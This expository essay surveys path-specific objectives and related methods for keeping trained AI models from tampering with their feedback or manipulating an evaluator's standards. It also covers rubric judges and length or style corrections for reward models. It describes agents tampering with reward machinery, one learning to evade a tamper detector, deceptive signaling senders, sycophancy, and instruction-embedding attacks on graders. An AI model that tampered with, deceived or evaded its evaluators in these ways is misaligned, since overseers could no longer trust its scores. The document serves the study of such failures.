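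The detector's failure supports removing the incentive to tamper instead of punishing tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering, and it caught the ordinary agent nearly every time. An agent then trained against the detector learned to turn between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from removing planning for later rewards rather than from decoupling. The approval agents took whichever action had the highest immediate approval, so they had no reason to seek out chances to tamper, though they still tampered when a block happened to be close by. Training on a single answer and its own score already involves no planning for later rewards, so the gain from decoupling is what matters for the bank case.

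Decoupling assumes the bonus is the same for every answer that might get the feedback. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback specifically on actions like itself, and they think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. In the example, suppose the formula adds 10 only to marks for answers that contain the same formula. A tampering answer then gets 10p on average and an honest one gets 2, so tampering scores higher only when p exceeds 0.2. This fits a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues, which they leave to future work, that the protection may survive as long as the model rarely picks such actions.

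Decoupled approval can protect the spreadsheet from an answer, but it can't protect the woman from a plea for sympathy at any value of p. She has to read the second answer to mark it, and if it contains a plea, reading it softens her.

### Other versions of the same method

Counterfactual reward functions score an agent by the rule that would have resulted from some harmless policy. They are path-specific objectives in which the scoring rule is the delicate variable and the baseline is a policy. Scoring by the current rule uses a fixed state as the baseline instead. So does a proposal in *Agent Incentives* for recommender systems, which is to learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the system according to the frozen model. The developer has to learn that model from behaviour the system hasn't already shaped. Otherwise the effect of changed opinions gets into the score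 through the model.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's context swapping trains many copies of a recommender in parallel and moves each copy to a different group of users at every step. A copy therefore seldom benefits from the tastes it has shaped. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a restricted policy baseline, which weakens the incentive to shape tastes but doesn't remove it, because each copy eventually returns to the same users. Carey adds the problem of self-fulfilling predictions to the list, because the counterfactual oracle also replaces a variable that the answer could influence.

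| Method | Delicate variable | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The machinery that records feedback | Its state after another answer from the same model |
| Counterfactual reward function | The scoring rule | The rule that would follow from a harmless policy |
| Scoring by the current rule | The scoring rule | The rule as it stands now |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | An earlier model of them |
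| Context swapping | The tastes of a group of users | The tastes of users that other copies have served |
| Counterfactual oracle | The facts that the answer is about | The facts when nobody reads the answer |

Jessica Taylor described the underlying calculation for one-step decisions in 2016, and that version applies to a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to many steps, where delicate and ordinary variables affect one another, and compared ways of choosing the default.

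### An ice-cream cone and a person in the way

Their first experiment is a tiny grid in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone. The long path always works, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the reward is 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can't get past while the person is there. A third action pushes the person into a river and clears the path. The person's position is the delicate variable.

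The experimenters also computed an "oracle" return, which the agents never see. It subtracts 11 for barging and represents what the designers really care about.

| Agent | What it does | Return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

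The path-specific agent computes each action's value as if the person were still on the path. The short path is then worth 0 and barging gains nothing, so the long path is best. The agent's return of 1 is much lower than the ordinary agent's, as it should be, because the visible reward leaves out the harm to the person.

The agent in the last row barges by accident in roughly one run in twenty, since its two returns differ by about 0.5 and each barge accounts for a difference of 11. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path and collects the 10. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a strength, because the agent adapts to a change it had no incentive to cause. But because the agent has no incentive to influence the person's position, it also has no incentive to pull the person out.

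The experimenters acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have solved this problem. The grid only illustrates a method meant for harms that nobody knows how to penalize.

### A recommender that changes its users

The second experiment has that feature. It adapts a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A system picks articles for a sample of users and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and appear in the sample more often, and by assumption all users become a little more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the view that a service may win loyal users by being good but shouldn't try to change their tastes. The experiment has no oracle return because the designers don't know what would count as a good change in someone's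 tastes.

Each network learns from users' responses by gradient descent, and every 10 steps the best-scoring networks replace the worst. With an unmodified score, this gradually makes users' tastes more predictable. The experimenters changed the score used to compare the networks, computing it from default preferences instead of the preferences the networks had helped to create. They tried all three kinds of default. The fixed state was the users' original preferences, the policy baseline was a recommender that chooses at random, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

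Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better early on, when it slowed learning, but ended with more drift because it eventually made the systems more accurate.

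None of the methods stopped the simulated users' tastes from drifting. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows them the same topics again and again. The path-specific score removes the reward for changing tastes, but an accurate recommender still changes them.

### The effect that remains

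Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability. A variable is stable if unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. Similarly, making users type a command before deleting files prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit variables of this sort, which are safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate interference.

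The scoring program in the bank case is plausibly stable. Few answers would rewrite it by chance, so a model with no incentive to do so will probably leave it alone. A reader's sympathies are less stable because many ordinary features of an answer affect them. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people meet competing influences all the time. They know of no way to prove that a variable is stable, though one example can show that it is unstable, and they point out that the earlier proposals rely on stability without acknowledging it.

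Instability is most worrying when the actions that earn a high score also tend to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who, given their current beliefs, is most interested in the content most likely to radicalize them. A recommender rewarded only for suiting the user's present tastes will still choose that content. They connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's criticism in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that a system may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its score, even when it has no incentive to do so.

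Carey's impact incentive describes this leftover effect. Let W be the variable, let δ measure the distance between two of its values, and choose a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on W, relative to some baseline policy, if for every optimal way of answering

E[δ(W under the optimal policy, W under the baseline policy)] > c

Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an impact incentive exists whenever doing as well as possible involves changing W, whether or not the change helps. The test on the diagram is therefore weaker. An impact incentive is possible whenever the choice can affect both W and the score, even if W can't affect the score.

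Suppose a third answer to the woman's question explains the accounts so clearly and kindly that its merit is 7.5 and it also raises her leniency by 2. Its ordinary score is 9.5. Its path-specific score is 7.5, which still beats the careful answer's 7, so training favours it. The model gains nothing from her leniency but still increases it. With a plain answer as the baseline and a threshold of 1, there is therefore an impact incentive on her leniency. The rise in leniency doesn't distort the path-specific score, which leaves it out. Any harm comes later, for example if she is also less critical when she decides what to do with her savings.

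A developer who wants to prevent the side effect could use an impact measure, a penalty for moving the variable away from its baseline. Suppose the developer subtracts 2 from the ordinary score for every point her leniency changes. The kind answer falls to 5.5, the plea to 2, and the careful answer wins with 7. But her leniency now affects the score again, so the incentive to control it returns. The model could keep the clear explanation and add a curt closing line that cancels her goodwill, managing her mood to avoid the penalty. That answer would get 7.5 and beat all the others.

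Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". They object that an impact measure can give a recommender an incentive to keep users from developing new interests. Similarly, an impact measure on the woman's standards would penalize an answer that gave her a good reason to revise them, while a path-specific objective would neither reward nor penalize the change.

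Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is that a system will deliberately manipulate people, because it removes that aim and still lets people change for other reasons. He recommends an impact measure when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent any drift. In his example, a recommender should actively protect users from political extremism spread by content creators, which a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to do. Ward and colleagues also concede that path-specific objectives don't help against echo chambers, and warn that combining them with impact measures would restore some of the bad incentives.

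### Language models and communication

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a case of training a language model on a path-specific objective. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments with grids and simulated users, in which the experimenters knew every variable exactly.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for reward models, which learn to predict the scores that people would give. It adds a penalty during the training of a reward model so that the model ignores features such as an answer's length or sycophancy. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its purpose is similar to that of a path-specific objective, because it keeps training from rewarding certain features. But the penalty changes what the learned scorer responds to, whereas a path-specific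 objective uses the score that a particular reader would have given in a different state. A developer using the penalty would therefore have to name the features to ignore, rather than the parts of the reader's state to hold fixed, as a path-specific objective requires.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used two small games to train a sender that earns reward by signaling to a receiver, which observes the signal before acting. In the first game, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and the receiver wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. It averages 2.9 if it always defends, because the receiver then never attacks, and 2.8 if it honestly retreats when weak, because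 the receiver then attacks it.

Ordinary training therefore produces the deceptive policy. Path-specific training removes the effect of the sender's signal on the receiver's decision. This leaves only the reward of 1 for doing what suits the sender's type, so the sender learns to be honest.

In the second game, the sender sees a number from 0 to 2, and the receiver bets on what it is after seeing the sender's signal. The sender earns its reward only through the receiver's bet, and one time in ten it would earn more if the receiver bet on the wrong number. Removing the signal's effect on the bet here leaves the sender no way to earn a reward. All policies score the same, so the sender learns nothing and the receiver gets no information.

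Sahbane and colleagues had more success in this game with shielding, which keeps the route open but blocks particular policies. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better-scoring one only if a check finds no deception. The check looks for cases where the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision and the receiver holds a false belief that the sender doesn't share. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, but it required a formal test for deception, a receiver with fixed behaviour, and a search through every possible situation. That search is feasible with three numbers but not with answers in ordinary language.

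## Why the reader's beliefs cannot simply be held fixed

In the second game that Sahbane and colleagues built, the sender could earn a reward only by influencing the receiver's bet, so removing that influence left the sender nothing to learn from. An answer likewise earns the woman's mark only by influencing her beliefs, because she can't judge it on its merits without forming beliefs about it. Her beliefs also look like delicate state, but if the developer fills them in from a default answer, her mark stops depending on the answer she read.

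### An objective that gives every answer the same score

Let B stand for her beliefs about the bank and the answer, and Z for the rest of her state, such as her mood and patience. On the merit route, the answer affects the score only through B. If the developer counts no other route, the score is a function S(B, Z) in which the answer itself doesn't appear. Filling in both variables from the default answer ā gives

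path-specific score of a = E[S(B(ā), Z(ā))]

The right-hand side does not contain a, so every answer gets the same score. Every way of answering is then optimal, and training does not favour a true answer over a blank one.

The two-answer example shows this in numbers. Suppose that after the default answer, a bare list of published figures, the reader would judge the merit to be 1 and her leniency would be 0.

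| Answer | Ordinary score | Leniency fixed at 0 | Merit judgment fixed at 1 | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker, with a plea | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Fixing only the merit judgment leaves leniency as the only thing that still varies, so the plea wins by 4 to 1. This is worse than fixing both the merit judgment and leniency.

The proof requires every counted route to pass through the reader's beliefs. If the scoring program also takes off a point for answers over 500 words, the objective does rank answers, but only by length. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, cutting off an agent's influence on a person prevents it from persuading, teaching or coordinating with them as well as from deceiving them.

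### Dividing her beliefs by subject

The developer therefore has to let some of her beliefs respond to the answer and fix the others. One way is to divide them by what they are about. Her merit beliefs concern the answer's claims, for example that the bad loans doubled last year, or that the forecast follows from the figures. Her standards concern what an answer must achieve to earn a given mark, and what she herself stands to gain or lose by giving it. If B now stands for the merit beliefs alone and N for the standards, the objective becomes

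path-specific score of a = E[S(B(a), N(ā))]

An answer can raise this score by convincing the reader that its reasoning is sound, but not by convincing her that rough guesses deserve a 9 or that a low mark will end the free service she relies on.

The split does not protect the reader from invented figures, because they raise her beliefs about the answer's merit and so count in full. The developer therefore still needs the remedies for false inputs. The developer also has to know what the reader's standards would have been if she had read a different answer, which nobody can observe directly.

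### Fixing the standards before she reads

A developer can avoid that guess by settling the standards in advance. Suppose the developer writes a rubric on Sunday that gives 4 points for the exact size of the bank's losses, 4 for sources and 2 for clarity. On Friday the woman decides only how far the answer meets each criterion, and the program adds up the points. Alternatively, a second evaluator who hasn't seen the answer could decide how many points to deduct for each fault. Both procedures remove the arrow from the answer to the standards in practice, not just in a calculation, as long as the person or model marking the answer keeps to the rubric.

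Model judges follow rubrics only partly. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) separated four influences on a judge's strictness: the rubric's content, its presentation, the rule for combining points, and the choice of judge model. Content mattered most, which suggests that a developer can set a judge's strictness by writing it into the rubric. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges follow a criterion's meaning, with less encouraging results. The experimenters took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and reversed the criterion while keeping the conversation and answer the same. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so bad reversals may explain some of the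 failures, although the experimenters checked the pairs by hand.

Even with a rubric, the judge also still reads the answer's own text. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that attacks that embedded instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that used rubrics. No rubric covers everything. The review describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation did not address one point and three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored according to the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

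### An answer that corrects the rubric

Even a rubric that everybody follows can be mistaken. Outsiders can't know the bank's losses to the nearest million, so the 4 points for an exact figure reward anyone who makes one up. Suppose the model could give any of three answers:

| Answer | Score by Sunday's rubric | Score if her standards can change as she reads |
|---|---|---|
| A range with good sources, and a sound argument that nobody outside the bank can know the exact figure | 6 | 10 |
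| An invented exact figure with weak sources | 8 | 8 |
| An invented exact figure with no sources, and a specious argument that sources only clutter an answer | 6 | 10 |

Under Sunday's rubric, the answer that gives a range loses the 4 points for an exact figure. If its argument convinces her, she gives it those points for a well-supported range. The answer without sources also loses 4 points, and gets them back if she falls for its bad argument.

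With the rubric fixed, the invented figure with weak sources scores highest, so training will favour invention. If the reader's standards can change, the sound argument and the specious one get the same score. Both affect the score through the same route, answer → merit beliefs → standards → score, because she has to believe an argument before it can change what she asks of an answer. Fixing her standards therefore blocks the specious argument but also a legitimate correction.

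Such corrections are common, because people often discover what is wrong with their criteria by applying them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". Its participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Some gave an output a bad grade solely to stay consistent with their earlier grades. In *iRULER* (2026), participants found logical flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to actual writing.

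One compromise is to score the answer by Sunday's rubric and pass its objection to a reviewer, who can correct the rubric for later answers. No answer can then raise its own score by arguing. But until the reviewer corrects the rubric, the honest range gets a 6 and the invented figure gets an 8, and the reviewer still has to decide whether the objection is sound. If the reviewer is a model, it may pull the rubric towards its own standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found this drift across three models, three sets of constraints and three datasets, and proposes checks that a revision must pass before it takes effect.

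### A belief on two routes at once

The developer might instead let the reader's standards change and work out afterwards how many points came from that change. This requires separating the points an answer earned because she thought it sound from the points it earned because that belief changed her standards. Both are effects of her merit beliefs, but the score E[S(B(a), N(ā))] includes only the first.

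Medical statisticians face the same difficulty. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) considers how to choose an HIV treatment for its chemical effect while holding constant how reliably patients take it. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) points out that a drug's toxicity can make this difficult, because toxicity affects whether patients keep taking the drug and can also directly affect whether the treatment fails.

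Toxicity is then a recanting witness. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, define this as a variable that the treatment directly affects and that lies on both a path the analyst counts and a path the analyst excludes. The name compares the variable to a witness who changes her story, because the calculation needs it to behave as if the patient took the drug along one path and didn't along the other. In the bank case, the answer is the treatment and the merit belief is the recanting witness. The belief affects the score directly, on the counted route, and also through the reader's standards, on the excluded route.

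Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that when a recanting witness exists, no set of experiments can in general determine the path-specific effect. When none exists, experiments can determine it if no hidden factor affects two of the variables. A stray "not" in Farquhar and colleagues' statement of this result reverses it. Farquhar and colleagues exempt effects within a single time-step, but in their model the delicate and ordinary variables affect each other only from one step to the next. The woman's beliefs about merit can change her standards before she gives her one mark, so the problem arises even when a single answer is scored once.

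### What no experiment can observe

Suppose the real answer is a prose explanation and the default answer is the bare list. Half of all readers conclude from the explanation that outsiders can't know the exact losses, and half reach the same conclusion from the list. Readers who reach it stop demanding an exact figure, and the others go on demanding one. They mark the explanation like this:

| Reader's view of the explanation | Demands an exact figure | Doesn't demand one |
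|---|---|---|
| Accepts its point | 5 | 9 |
| Rejects its point | 3 | 3 |

The path-specific score combines each reader's belief after the explanation with the standards she would have had after the list. If the same people accept the point from either answer, half of the combined scores are 9 and half are 3, and the average is 6. But if the explanation convinces exactly the people whom the list would not, half of the scores are 5 and half are 3, and the average is 4.

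Every experiment gives the same results in both cases. If the developer shows the list to one group and the explanation to another, half of each group will accept the point. Showing both to the same reader doesn't help, because what she learns from the first will affect how she responds to the second.

Steen and Vansteelandt derive the general formula. In the notation of the bank case, the path-specific score is the sum, over every combination of b, b′ and n, of

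S(b, n) × P(N = n after ā, given belief b′) × P(B(a) = b and B(ā) = b′)

Experiments can supply the first two factors but not the third, which is the probability that the same reader would believe b after the real answer and b′ after the default. Analysts often assume that each variable has its own independent background factors, but this doesn't help here because the same reader's background shapes both beliefs.

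Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that an analyst can still measure the two routes through the witness together. A route that bypasses the witness can sometimes be measured too, as the HIV study found for the effect through adherence alone. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions that make this possible. In the bank case, an answer takes this route when it changes the reader's standards without changing her merit beliefs, for instance by quoting a much worse forecast beside its own.

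A developer could therefore count every effect on the score that passes through the reader's merit beliefs, including any resulting change in her standards, and exclude effects that bypass those beliefs. This would give the well-argued range its 10 and ignore the flattering comparison, but it would also give a 10 to the specious argument against sources.

Even this objective cannot be achieved if a hidden trait affects both the reader's merit beliefs and her standards. For example, a trusting person may believe more readily and also ask for less. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the criterion then has to treat the linked variables as one, which brings the conflict back. The developer could deal with a known trait by measuring it before the reader reads anything, perhaps with a questionnaire.

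### Assumptions and substitutes

Le and colleagues describe two assumptions that would make the separate routes measurable. One is that merit beliefs and standards don't interact, so relaxed standards add the same number of points whatever the reader believes. In the example, this would hold if readers who reject the point gave the explanation a 7 instead of a 3 once they stopped demanding an exact figure. Relaxed standards would then add 4 points for everyone, and the average would be 6 whether or not the same people accept both answers. The two-answer example makes this assumption by adding leniency to a merit judgment. Real marks probably violate it, since a reader who thinks an answer is wrong has little reason to raise its mark when she lowers her standards.

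The other assumption is that all the relationships are linear and that changing the answer shifts the merit beliefs of all similar readers by the same amount. For example, the explanation might leave every such reader 10 percentage points more confident in the bank than the list would. The developer could then use the reader's belief after one answer to work out what she would have believed after the other. A developer can test for interaction by assigning standards to readers at random, but can't fully test the assumption of equal shifts, because that would require knowing what the same person would have believed after each answer.

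A model judge is easier to study than a person. The developer can run it on one answer, restore its starting state, and run it on another with the same random draws to see both outcomes for the same judge. Finding out what the model believes after each answer is still difficult.

For people, statisticians have a substitute for holding beliefs fixed. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes effects that replace a person's own value of a variable with a random draw from a group's values. In the bank case, the standards would come from a randomly chosen reader of the default answer. The average score is then 5, whether or not the same people would accept both answers. A second evaluator who hasn't seen the answer serves the same purpose.

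The 5 is a reasonable training score because the answer can't raise it by influencing the randomly chosen reader's standards. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know how much of this woman's 9 came through her own standards. Le and colleagues tested a related substitute, the recanting twin, which uses a random draw in place of the witness's value on one of the conflicting paths. Across four scenarios and 320 simulated settings, its results differed from the original effects on whether a route raised or lowered the outcome in 5% to 43% of cases, and on which route mattered more in 15% to 56%. Varying an answer's claims and its presentation independently can avoid some of these hypothetical comparisons.

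### Which side of the line a belief falls on

The graph shows that the developer has to distinguish the merit beliefs, the standards, and whatever affects the standards without passing through the merit beliefs, but it doesn't show which group a particular belief belongs to. Suppose the answer correctly reports that deposit insurance covers all of the woman's savings. She can check this claim about the bank's customers, so her belief in it looks like a merit belief. But the belief also changes what she has at stake, and she may mark the forecast more generously once she has less to lose. If the developer treats the belief as part of her interests and holds it fixed, the answer gets no credit for telling her something she badly needed to know.

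Similar doubts arise when people revise their own criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users changed their criteria after they saw a model's outputs. It raises the question of how much of this is a genuine change in what they value and how much is a response to those particular outputs. Either way, the outputs cause the change in criteria.

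The sound argument against the rubric and the specious one also follow the same arrows in the same order. To reward only the sound one, the developer needs a way to test whether an argument gave her good reasons to change her mind.

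## Separating what an answer claims from how it is presented

No experiment can make the comparisons needed to divide the woman's beliefs into merit and standards, because a recanting witness has to believe two things at once. A developer can instead divide the answer into claims and presentation. The claims are the statements about the bank and the reasons given for them. The presentation is the rest of the text, including its length, order, headings and tone. A writer can put the same claims in two styles, or two sets of claims in one style, and the developer can show each version to different readers.

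### A cigarette without nicotine

This approach comes from medical statistics. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) ask how much of smoking's effect on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. The traditional definition uses imaginary people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Nobody can observe such people. But if nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke harms the heart without affecting blood pressure, then people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes match the imaginary people, and a trial can recruit them.

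Separable effects are the effects of parts of a treatment that an experimenter can vary independently, such as the nicotine and the other toxins in cigarettes. Each part must act only along its own routes. For the bank answer, the claims must affect the score only through the woman's judgment of merit, and the presentation only through the rest of her state, such as her patience and sympathy. If both conditions hold, the score for strong claims in a dull presentation shows what merit alone would earn.

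Under the same conditions, a researcher can sometimes predict the new cigarette's effect before anyone makes it. Suppose that 10% of smokers with high blood pressure and 4% of smokers with normal blood pressure have a heart attack, and that 60% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have high blood pressure. The heart attack rate among ordinary smokers is then 7.6%. For smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes, the researcher combines the smokers' heart attack rates with the non-smokers' blood pressure and gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. This prediction also requires that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can test it.

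The method depends on finding parts that someone can change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies it to exams. One algebra question in New York required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three, so students who were still learning English could fail it without being bad at algebra. No experimenter can assign people to be English learners, but a teacher can teach vocabulary, so Suk and Lyu split the status into parts such as vocabulary and understanding of classroom English. "Style" also has several parts, and a developer has to say which one a writer should change.

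### Four versions of one answer

Suppose the developer writes four versions of the bank answer and gives each to a different group of readers, chosen at random. These are their average marks:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claims | 4 | 6 |
| Strong claims | 7 | 8 |

Starting from the plain answer with weak claims, the effects are:

claims effect = 7 − 4 = 3

presentation effect = 6 − 4 = 2

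interaction = 8 − 7 − 6 + 4 = −1

They add up to 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is the whole difference between the best version and the worst.

The interaction is negative because polish adds 2 points to weak claims but only 1 to strong ones. Better claims add 3 points to a plain answer but only 2 to a polished one. Presentation's share of the 4 points depends on the order of the changes, so no single share is correct. It is 2 if the developer polishes the answer first and 1 if they improve the claims first.

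In training, the developer can give every answer the score its claims would have received in the plain version. A polished answer with weak claims then scores 4 instead of 6, below a plain answer that scores 5. This is a path-specific objective with plain presentation as the default, and nobody has to guess what a reader's mood would have been. It still rewards an answer whose claims persuade the woman to give up her standards, whether or not the argument is sound.

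### Correcting for length with a regression

Developers seldom have four matched versions. They have thousands of answers with scores, and the cheapest correction is to estimate how the scores vary with length and take that part out. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The judge favoured long answers, so they fitted a logistic regression to its verdicts:

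log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The length term is a coefficient multiplied by a measure of the difference in length that levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.69 and the instruction term is 0, the model wins 57% of the time, compared with 40% without the length term.

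To check the correction, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and compared the results with its own standard answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

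A length correction can be gamed. If a developer shortens the answers that a model does badly on, the regression may attribute the low scores to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes low scores to the model before attributing them to length.

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, adopted a similar correction in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the regression that ranks the models. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

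Such corrections are now routine. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that corrects for length and formatting, and also for loading time, which is not part of the answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends Arena's method to emojis and emotional tone.

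This kind of regression uses existing answers, so it can't distinguish points given for length from points given for something that tends to come with length. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If such cases are common, the length coefficient includes some credit for quality, and the correction removes that credit.

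Correcting for length can also leave most of the influence of presentation in place. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a test in which judges choose the better of two descriptions of somebody's emotions. A predictor given only the lengths of the descriptions and which models had written them scored 65.8, where guessing gives about 50. A judge trained to read the text scored 66.5. Length alone gave 56.1 and the writer's identity alone gave 65.5, so matching the descriptions for length made little difference. The study suggests that people's choices went with each model's recognisable style. But a better model may both write in a recognisable style and describe emotions better, so removing style could also remove signs of real quality, as the study acknowledges.

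### Rewriting an answer and scoring it again

An experiment avoids some of these problems. The developer has a language model change one feature of an answer, scores both versions, and takes the difference. The difficulty is getting the model to change only that feature.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a film review full of spelling mistakes that a reward model scored at −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite the review so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

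Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review again so that it began with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the comparison correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference.

This works exactly if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and don't interact with the feature under study. The four versions of the bank answer violate the second assumption. Suppose the rewriter polishes everything it touches. The developer starts with strong claims in plain form (scored 7), asks for weak claims and gets a polished weak answer (6), then asks for the strong claims back and gets a polished strong answer (8). A single rewrite gives a claims effect of 7 − 6 = 1. The double rewrite gives 8 − 6 = 2, which is right for polished answers, but the effect among plain ones is 3.

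Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models. Simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimated effect of length than the double rewrite did, and they conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of the simple comparison. One reward model, designed to be less biased towards length, had improved less than it seemed and may have started penalising complexity.

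So a developer who corrects for length based on a raw correlation may correct too much. But the result concerns only a few reward models and doesn't establish that length has no effect on human readers or other judges.

These experiments require somebody to choose the feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to suggest features. The model sees two answers and which one a reward model scored higher, then describes something that might explain the difference, such as a friendlier tone. Another model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He and colleagues then used the explanations that passed as good examples for further training.

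On one reward model, 48.44% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. More than half of the trained explainer's suggestions failed, even though it was trained on this test. Reading two answers and guessing why one scored higher is evidently an unreliable way to find out what a scorer rewards.

### Training the scorer to ignore a feature

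Rewriting and regression measure the effect of presentation. A developer can also try to build a scorer that presentation does not affect. Wang and colleagues try this by sorting answers into groups by a chosen feature, such as length, and penalising the reward model during training if its scores are distributed differently across the groups.

The paper compares an unconditional and a conditional version of the penalty. The unconditional version applies it to all answers together. If long answers are better on average, this pushes the reward model not to reflect a real difference. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected, so length can still correlate with quality overall.

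To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues arranged a set of training examples so that "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They trained a language model on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of the questions had the phrase in all 50 answers. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. However, the user's tentative suggestion was always correct in these questions, so the phrase was true as well as agreeable. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a feature, but not that the answers were better without it.

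Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which a topic such as the music was associated with positive reviews. The stronger, conditional penalty reduced the models' reliance on the topic but lowered average accuracy from about 74% to about 60%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to about 88%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to well above 90%.

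*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the features that ought to count rather than the features to ignore. For each question, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

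The reward model also learns from ties. Srivastava and colleagues pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them as equally good. If the question is how to bake bread, a long, well-organised answer about the woman's bank is as useless as a short, messy one. These ties teach the reward model that length and organisation should not raise a score by themselves, without anyone having to list those features or rewrite anything.

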